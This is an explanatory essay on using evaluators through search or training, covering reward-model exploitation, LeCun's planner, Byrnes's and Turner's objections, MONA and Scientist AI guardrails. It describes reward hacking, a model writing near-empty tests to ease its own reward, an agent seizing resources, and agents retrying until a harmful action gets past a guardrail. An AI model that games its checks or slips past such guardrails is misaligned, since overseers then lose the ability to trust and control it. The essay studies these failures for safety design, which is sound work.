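A builder with a working evaluator can use it to choose among candidates when the system acts, or to train a policy that then acts without it. For language models, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) contrasts using the reward model as a "reranker" with using it as a training objective. A fair comparison of the two approaches uses the same evaluator and starting model for both.

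### One evaluator, two uses

In the ideal case, explicit search and a trained policy give nearly the same result, because best-of-n comes close to the distribution that training with a KL penalty aims for.

With a pass-or-fail verifier, explicit search and a trained policy can match exactly. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 10% of the time, gives a wrong answer that the verifier accepts 2% of the time, and otherwise gives answers that it rejects. A system that samples until an answer passes is right 10 times out of 12, or 83% of the time. Ideal training approaches the same 83% as the KL penalty weakens, because it raises the probabilities of correct and incorrect accepted answers by the same factor. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, call this behaviour a filter. In practice, training often departs from the filter, and search and training also differ in what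 people can inspect and change afterwards.

### What explicit search offers

Search keeps the objective separate from the model. *Test-Time Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (2026), a paper on image-generating models, notes that post-training "binds each reward to one checkpoint", so engineers have to repeat it for every new model, reward and version. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) also describes selection at decision time as more flexible when objectives change. If developers find that their reward model overrates long answers, a best-of-n system can use a corrected one for the next question, while a policy that has already learned to write long answers needs more training. Planners with a value function are less flexible than best-of-n systems because engineers have to replace the value function too.

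The number of candidates also limits how far search can exploit errors in the evaluator, because best-of-16 makes no answer more than 16 times as likely. If a model writes a particular exploit once in a million answers, best-of-16 returns it at most 16 times in a million. A KL penalty limits only the average shift, so a trained policy can use its whole allowance to make one answer much more likely. Raising that exploit from one in a million to 10% of all answers takes a KL divergence of only about 1.06, compared with 1.83 for best-of-16. The 16-fold limit applies to a single decision with fixed proposals. Planners that refine their proposals in rounds, such as the cross-entropy method, can far exceed it.

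A search program can record every candidate and its score, so an auditor can look for cases where the evaluator scored a bad answer above a good one and have people label them. A policy that answers directly leaves no record of the alternatives. A search record doesn't show why a plan lost, though, and it is less useful for planners like MuZero, whose imagined states people can't read.

Finally, selection leaves the model's weights alone. If the evaluator turns out to be badly wrong, setting n to 1 restores the original model.

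### How training changes a verifier's errors

Selection passes on whatever errors the verifier accepts, in the proportions in which the model makes them. Training can make these errors rarer or much more common. Li and colleagues measured this in a system small enough to calculate the probability of every answer. Their transformer has about 100,000 parameters and multiplies single digits, with 64 questions and 100 possible answers. For each question, the verifier accepts the right answer and one specific wrong answer. The researchers varied how many questions share the same wrong answer, which doesn't change the verifier's error rate.

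| Source of the accepted answers | Share that are wrong |
|---|---|
| Starting model, before training | about 13% |
| Trained, each wrong answer accepted on one question only | 2.5% |
| Trained, one wrong answer accepted on all 64 questions | 16% |
| The same, with three times the learning rate | about 73% |

The first row also shows what selection would return. Li and colleagues calculated this baseline from the model's probabilities and didn't run best-of-n. The 16% is an average over ten runs, which ranged from 2% to 56% with a median of 11%, so the effect at that learning rate is uncertain. At the higher rate, the share of wrong answers rose in all ten runs.

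The results depend on the pattern of errors because all the questions share one set of weights. When the model earns a reward for a wrong answer on one question, the update makes that answer more likely on other questions too. Where the verifier rejects the answer, training makes it less likely again. In a simplified analysis, a wrong answer becomes more common as long as the verifier accepts it on a larger share of questions than the model's overall pass rate. An answer accepted on half the questions would therefore become more common while the model passes 40% of the time and less common once it passes 60%. The real models only partly met the assumptions, and the rule doesn't predict where training ends up. In a control experiment with separate parameters for each question, the pattern almost disappeared.

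With isolated errors, the trained model was right 97% of the time in a single attempt. Selection would be right about 87% of the time and would need many attempts on hard questions. On the hardest questions, the starting model gave the right answer about 1% of the time and the accepted wrong answer about 4%, so selection would return the wrong answer about four times in five.

This toy system suggests what to look for in a larger one. An answer key with scattered misprints may do little harm in training. A test suite that accepts the same trick on every problem is much more dangerous, and making it reject that trick matters more than reducing the total number of errors. In the toy system, two repairs that removed equally many errors from the verifier led to true accuracies up to 38 points apart.

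There is little other direct evidence beyond OpenAI's 2022 comparison of best-of-n with reinforcement learning.

### A policy that never meets the evaluator

A builder can also use a policy trained by imitation, without involving the evaluator. Bakshi and Bose derive an exact account of how a planner's return differs from that of the imitation policy it starts from, assuming an environment without randomness. At each step, the difference has four parts:

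- the gain from selecting among the noisy proposals;
- minus the return lost by adding noise to the policy's plan;
- plus or minus the effect of executing an average of plans and not a single one;
- plus or minus whatever happens after the planning horizon.

The planner outperforms the policy only if the total over the whole episode is positive. In a simulator, a tester can measure all four terms and decide whether to improve the evaluator, the proposals or the horizon, or to run the policy instead.

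### LeCun's planner with built-in costs

The best-known proposal for putting explicit search at the centre of an AI system comes from Yann LeCun, a deep learning pioneer. LeCun (2022), in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, describes an agent with a world model, a module that proposes actions, and a cost module. The agent uses model predictive control to find the sequence of actions with the lowest total predicted cost. The cost of a predicted state s has two parts:

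C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s)

The intrinsic cost (IC) is built in, and training can't change it. It covers things like damage, low battery, dangerous heat and, more ambitiously, discomfort at human pain. The critic (TC) is a learned network that predicts future intrinsic costs. Both are weighted sums of smaller terms, and a module called the configurator sets the weights for each task.

LeCun argues that writing an objective is simpler than programming each behaviour, and more robust, because the agent can find a new way to meet the objective when conditions change. Keeping the intrinsic cost fixed should also prevent the agent from drifting towards bad behaviour. But the configurator can change the weights on the cost terms, so a fixed safety term could still have very little influence.

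In *World Models*, an April 2026 lecture at Brown University, LeCun presented a version with a task objective, which measures whether the plan succeeds, and guardrail objectives, which score each predicted state for safety. LeCun advises researchers to abandon reinforcement learning in favour of planning, and to use reinforcement learning only to adjust the world model or the critic when a plan doesn't produce the predicted outcome. LeCun's company, AMI Labs, promises systems that plan "subject to safety guardrails" for uses such as industrial process control, robotics and healthcare.

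The lecture slides describe guardrails both as constraints and as costs. If breaking a guardrail adds 5 to the cost and finishing the task sooner saves 8, a planner that minimizes total cost will break the guardrail. A hard constraint would rule that plan out if the world model predicts the violation.

#### Byrnes's objection

*LeCun's “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (Byrnes, 2023) argues that nobody knows how to write an intrinsic cost that would make a highly capable agent of this kind controllable or kind. Some of the drives LeCun proposed in 2022 make an agent harder to control. An agent that wants a full battery and suspects people may not recharge it has a reason to secure its own power supply. Removing such drives isn't enough, because an agent that wants to design a better solar cell also has reasons to keep running and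 gather resources.

LeCun's paper only sketches the social drives, so Byrnes imagines engineers building them by having people rate video frames for signs of human joy, praise and pain, then training a network to predict the ratings. The engineers freeze the network and install it in the intrinsic cost. An agent could then score very well by strapping people to beds and giving them heroin, since they would be near it, seem happy and thank it profusely.

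The frozen network and the critic are both learned, and both have to be right about situations unlike their training data. The network has to judge new scenes, and the critic has to predict the cost of plans that nobody has tried. Byrnes calls both problems adversarial because the agent's search looks for whatever scores well. For example, the agent might edit a film of happy people until odd textures in the image push the score far above that of any real scene, and freezing the network doesn't correct such errors.

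Byrnes leaves open the possibility of solving the problem, since human kindness shows that some mechanism can produce such motives, and encourages LeCun to work on it. *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, a reply to Byrnes, suggests changes to the architecture that might help. The 2026 version emphasizes tasks and guardrails instead of drives like hunger, which answers only part of the objection. How much of the rest applies depends on the guardrail. Engineers can write a limit on reactor pressure as a formula, although the system still has to estimate the pressure correctly. They have no formula for human wellbeing, so a guardrail for that would be a learned evaluator with the usual weaknesses.

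### The argument about maximizing a grader's score

Turner's 2022 essay on reward concerned trained policies. Later that year, Turner argued separately against building agents that aim to get a high score from a grader. Turner imagines a mother who wants her son to work hard at school. She can make him care about working hard or about doing whatever she would judge to be hard work. If he cares about her judgment, he behaves well at first. As he gets cleverer, he notices that she rates plans more highly when they bring him near the gym teacher she has a crush on. Eventually he looks for anything that raises her rating, whether or not it involves work.

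An agent that only maximizes a grader's score has no reason to avoid the grader's mistakes, and the more plans it can consider, the more mistakes it will find. It can exploit them without tampering with the grader, since the grader can be a purely mathematical function. Turner thinks simple goals have the same problem, because a grader that reliably recognizes planted flowers, whatever plan a superintelligent agent devises, seems about as hard to build as one for human values. Turner takes this as a sign that the design itself is at fault, and estimates a roughly 95% chance that nobody will train a grader secure against an equally intelligent agent.

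Turner doesn't object to all planning. Someone who thinks of five outings and picks the one that sounds most fun isn't a score maximizer in this sense, and an agent with only a few simple actions has few ways to exploit a grader's mistakes. Best-of-16 is a mild case because the language model that writes the answers hasn't been optimized against the reward model. The argument is stronger when the proposals have been optimized against the evaluator, as in a long evolutionary search. A builder who trains a language model on a reward model should therefore use a different reward model to select among its answers, since the language model may already have learned to exploit the first one's mistakes.

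#### Shah's reply

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher at Google DeepMind, accepted that score maximizers have this problem and asked how the alternative avoids it. Developers can also make mistakes when they try to make an agent value diamonds. Suppose they mistake pictures of diamonds for real ones and reward the plan that produced the pictures. The agent may learn to value pictures, and a capable agent will then pursue them as effectively as a score maximizer pursues scores. Shah thinks both failures occur because plans are hard to judge accurately.

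Turner answered that values can be imperfect without causing disaster. An agent that values diamonds tries to avoid mistaking other objects for diamonds, whereas a score maximizer seeks out such errors. Another participant added that a score maximizer has two requirements, that the agent pursue the score and that the grader withstand everything the agent can think of, while an agent with values needs only the right values. Shah agreed with this count but not with the conclusion, because instilling the right values already requires accurate judgments of the agent's behaviour.

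By the end, Shah and the other participant agreed that neither design was obviously better, although the other participant still thought instilled values were more promising. Shah leaned towards graders for goals that developers can't yet state, because a grader can favour plans that help people work out what they want. Both expected tools that show why an AI chose a plan to help with either design.

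The exchange was conceptual and included no experiments, but it clarified when each design needs a reliable evaluator. A planner needs one that stays reliable under search for as long as the planner runs, while a trained policy needs one during training, and any errors from that stage remain in its weights. Neither side showed which kind of error does more damage.

### Search results that end up in the weights

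Many systems combine search with training, as MuZero does when its policy network learns from its own search. LeCun proposes a similar method in which an agent plans a good sequence of actions and a fast policy is trained to imitate them. The policy can act alone on familiar tasks or give the planner a starting point. *Diffusion Alignment as Variational Expectation-Maximization* (2025) takes a similar approach with diffusion models, storing search results in the weights so that the model can generate outputs without extensive computation.

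For language models, the corresponding method is best-of-n distillation, which trains a model to write the answers that best-of-n would select, as in Google DeepMind's BOND (2024). Distillation avoids drawing n answers each time the model is used, but if developers repeat it, n no longer limits the amount of optimization. Suppose a model learns to match best-of-2 exactly. Drawing two answers from the new model and keeping the better one is then equivalent to best-of-4 with the original. After ten such rounds, each comparing only two answers at a time, the model writes as if it had picked the best of 1,024 answers from the original.

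Distillation also brings back the other drawbacks of training. The evaluator's errors enter the weights, and setting n to 1 no longer restores the original model. An auditor should test both the policy alone and the complete planner, and ask how many rounds of distillation the policy went through and which evaluators were used.

### Networks that learn to plan

A policy may also search internally without any planning code. The best evidence comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto targets and a wrong push can make the level unsolvable. In 2019, Arthur Guez and colleagues at DeepMind trained a recurrent network on Sokoban with model-free reinforcement learning. The network had no world model or search program, but like a planner, it solved more levels when given extra time to compute before its first move.

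In 2025, Thomas Bush and colleagues trained probes to read from the activations of a network of this type where the player would walk and where it would push the boxes. The probes revealed plans that developed over the network's computation steps and resembled a search working forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. When the researchers altered these plans, the agent's behaviour changed accordingly. The plans emerged at about the same stage of training as the agent's ability to benefit from extra computation time.

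Reading the code can show that a system has no explicit search, but it can't rule out planning inside the network. Evidence of planning also doesn't show that the network scores its plans by predicted reward. The Sokoban network could represent a route to the targets without representing reward at all. For an auditor, internal planning combines drawbacks of both designs, since the system considers alternatives but keeps no log of them and has no separate evaluator to replace. Giving a policy extra computation steps, where its design allows that, is an easy first test for internal planning.

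### Designs between the two

#### MONA

MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", is a training method that Google DeepMind researchers, including Shah, published in 2025. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with all the rewards that follow it. MONA credits it only with its immediate reward plus an overseer's estimate of how useful it will be later:

ordinary training: rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

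MONA: rₜ + approvalₜ

In one MONA experiment, a language model first writes tests for a program and then writes the program. Under ordinary training, easy tests lead to a reward at the second step, so the model learns to write tests that check almost nothing. Under MONA, an overseer judges the tests on their own merits, and the model gets no reward for making the second step easier.

A planner can score only the next action, using an overseer's approval, without simulating what happens afterward. Whether the agent searches this way or uses a policy trained on the same approval, it has no incentive to set up a loophole several steps in advance. It can still exploit mistakes in the approval, and it won't learn good strategies whose value the overseer doesn't recognize.

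#### AssistanceZero

AssistanceZero, which Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses explicit search to plan when the goal is uncertain. It plays an assistance game, in which a person and an AI share a reward function that only the person knows. It extends AlphaZero's tree search with a network that predicts the person's actions and the rewards. In a version of Minecraft, the AI helps a person build a structure and has to infer the goal, out of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possibilities, from what the person builds.

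AssistanceZero outperformed model-free reinforcement learning and imitation learning in this game, and it reduced the number of actions real players needed in a study. A planner that learns the intended reward can therefore work even when there are very many possible goals. The AI still depends on its model of how people behave, so if it incorrectly infers why a player removed a block, it will plan for the wrong building.

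#### Scientist AI

Bengio and colleagues propose a system without goals, which they call "Scientist AI". One part would generate theories to explain observations, and another would use these theories to answer questions with probabilities. As a guardrail for an agent, the system would estimate the chance that a proposed action causes harm, and a program would block the action if that chance was too high.

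The guardrail doesn't act on high scores, but the agent's search can still get a harmful action past it. If the guardrail wrongly clears 1% of harmful actions, an agent that proposes 100 different ones has a 63% chance of getting at least one through, assuming independent errors. Builders should limit retries and treat repeated refusals as a warning sign. The 2025 paper is a research plan and doesn't report results from a working Scientist AI.

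### Which conditions favour which design

In many systems, the practical choice is how much to search on top of a trained policy. These conditions push the answer one way or the other:

| Consideration | Favours explicit search | Favours a trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to the objective | people expect to correct it often | the objective is stable, and retraining is affordable |
| Time for each decision | enough to compare many candidates | too little, as when a robot catches a falling cup |
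| Checker | an exact one is available when the system runs | an exact one is available only in training, such as an answer key |
| Pattern of the evaluator's errors | the same trick passes on many inputs | errors are scattered, and developers can measure true quality during training |
| Starting model | good candidates appear within an affordable number of draws | good candidates are too rare to find by sampling, but training can make them more common |
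| Rare exploits | the cap on a small n keeps them rare | developers can find and remove them before release |
| Oversight | auditors need a record of the rejected options | auditors can test one frozen policy thoroughly |
| Evaluator ranks proposals no better than chance | no | yes, if the policy learned by imitation and not from that evaluator |
| Gains from planning ahead | large, with an accurate world model | small, or lost to noise in the proposals |
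| Loopholes that take several steps to set up | score only the next action, by an overseer's approval | train with MONA |
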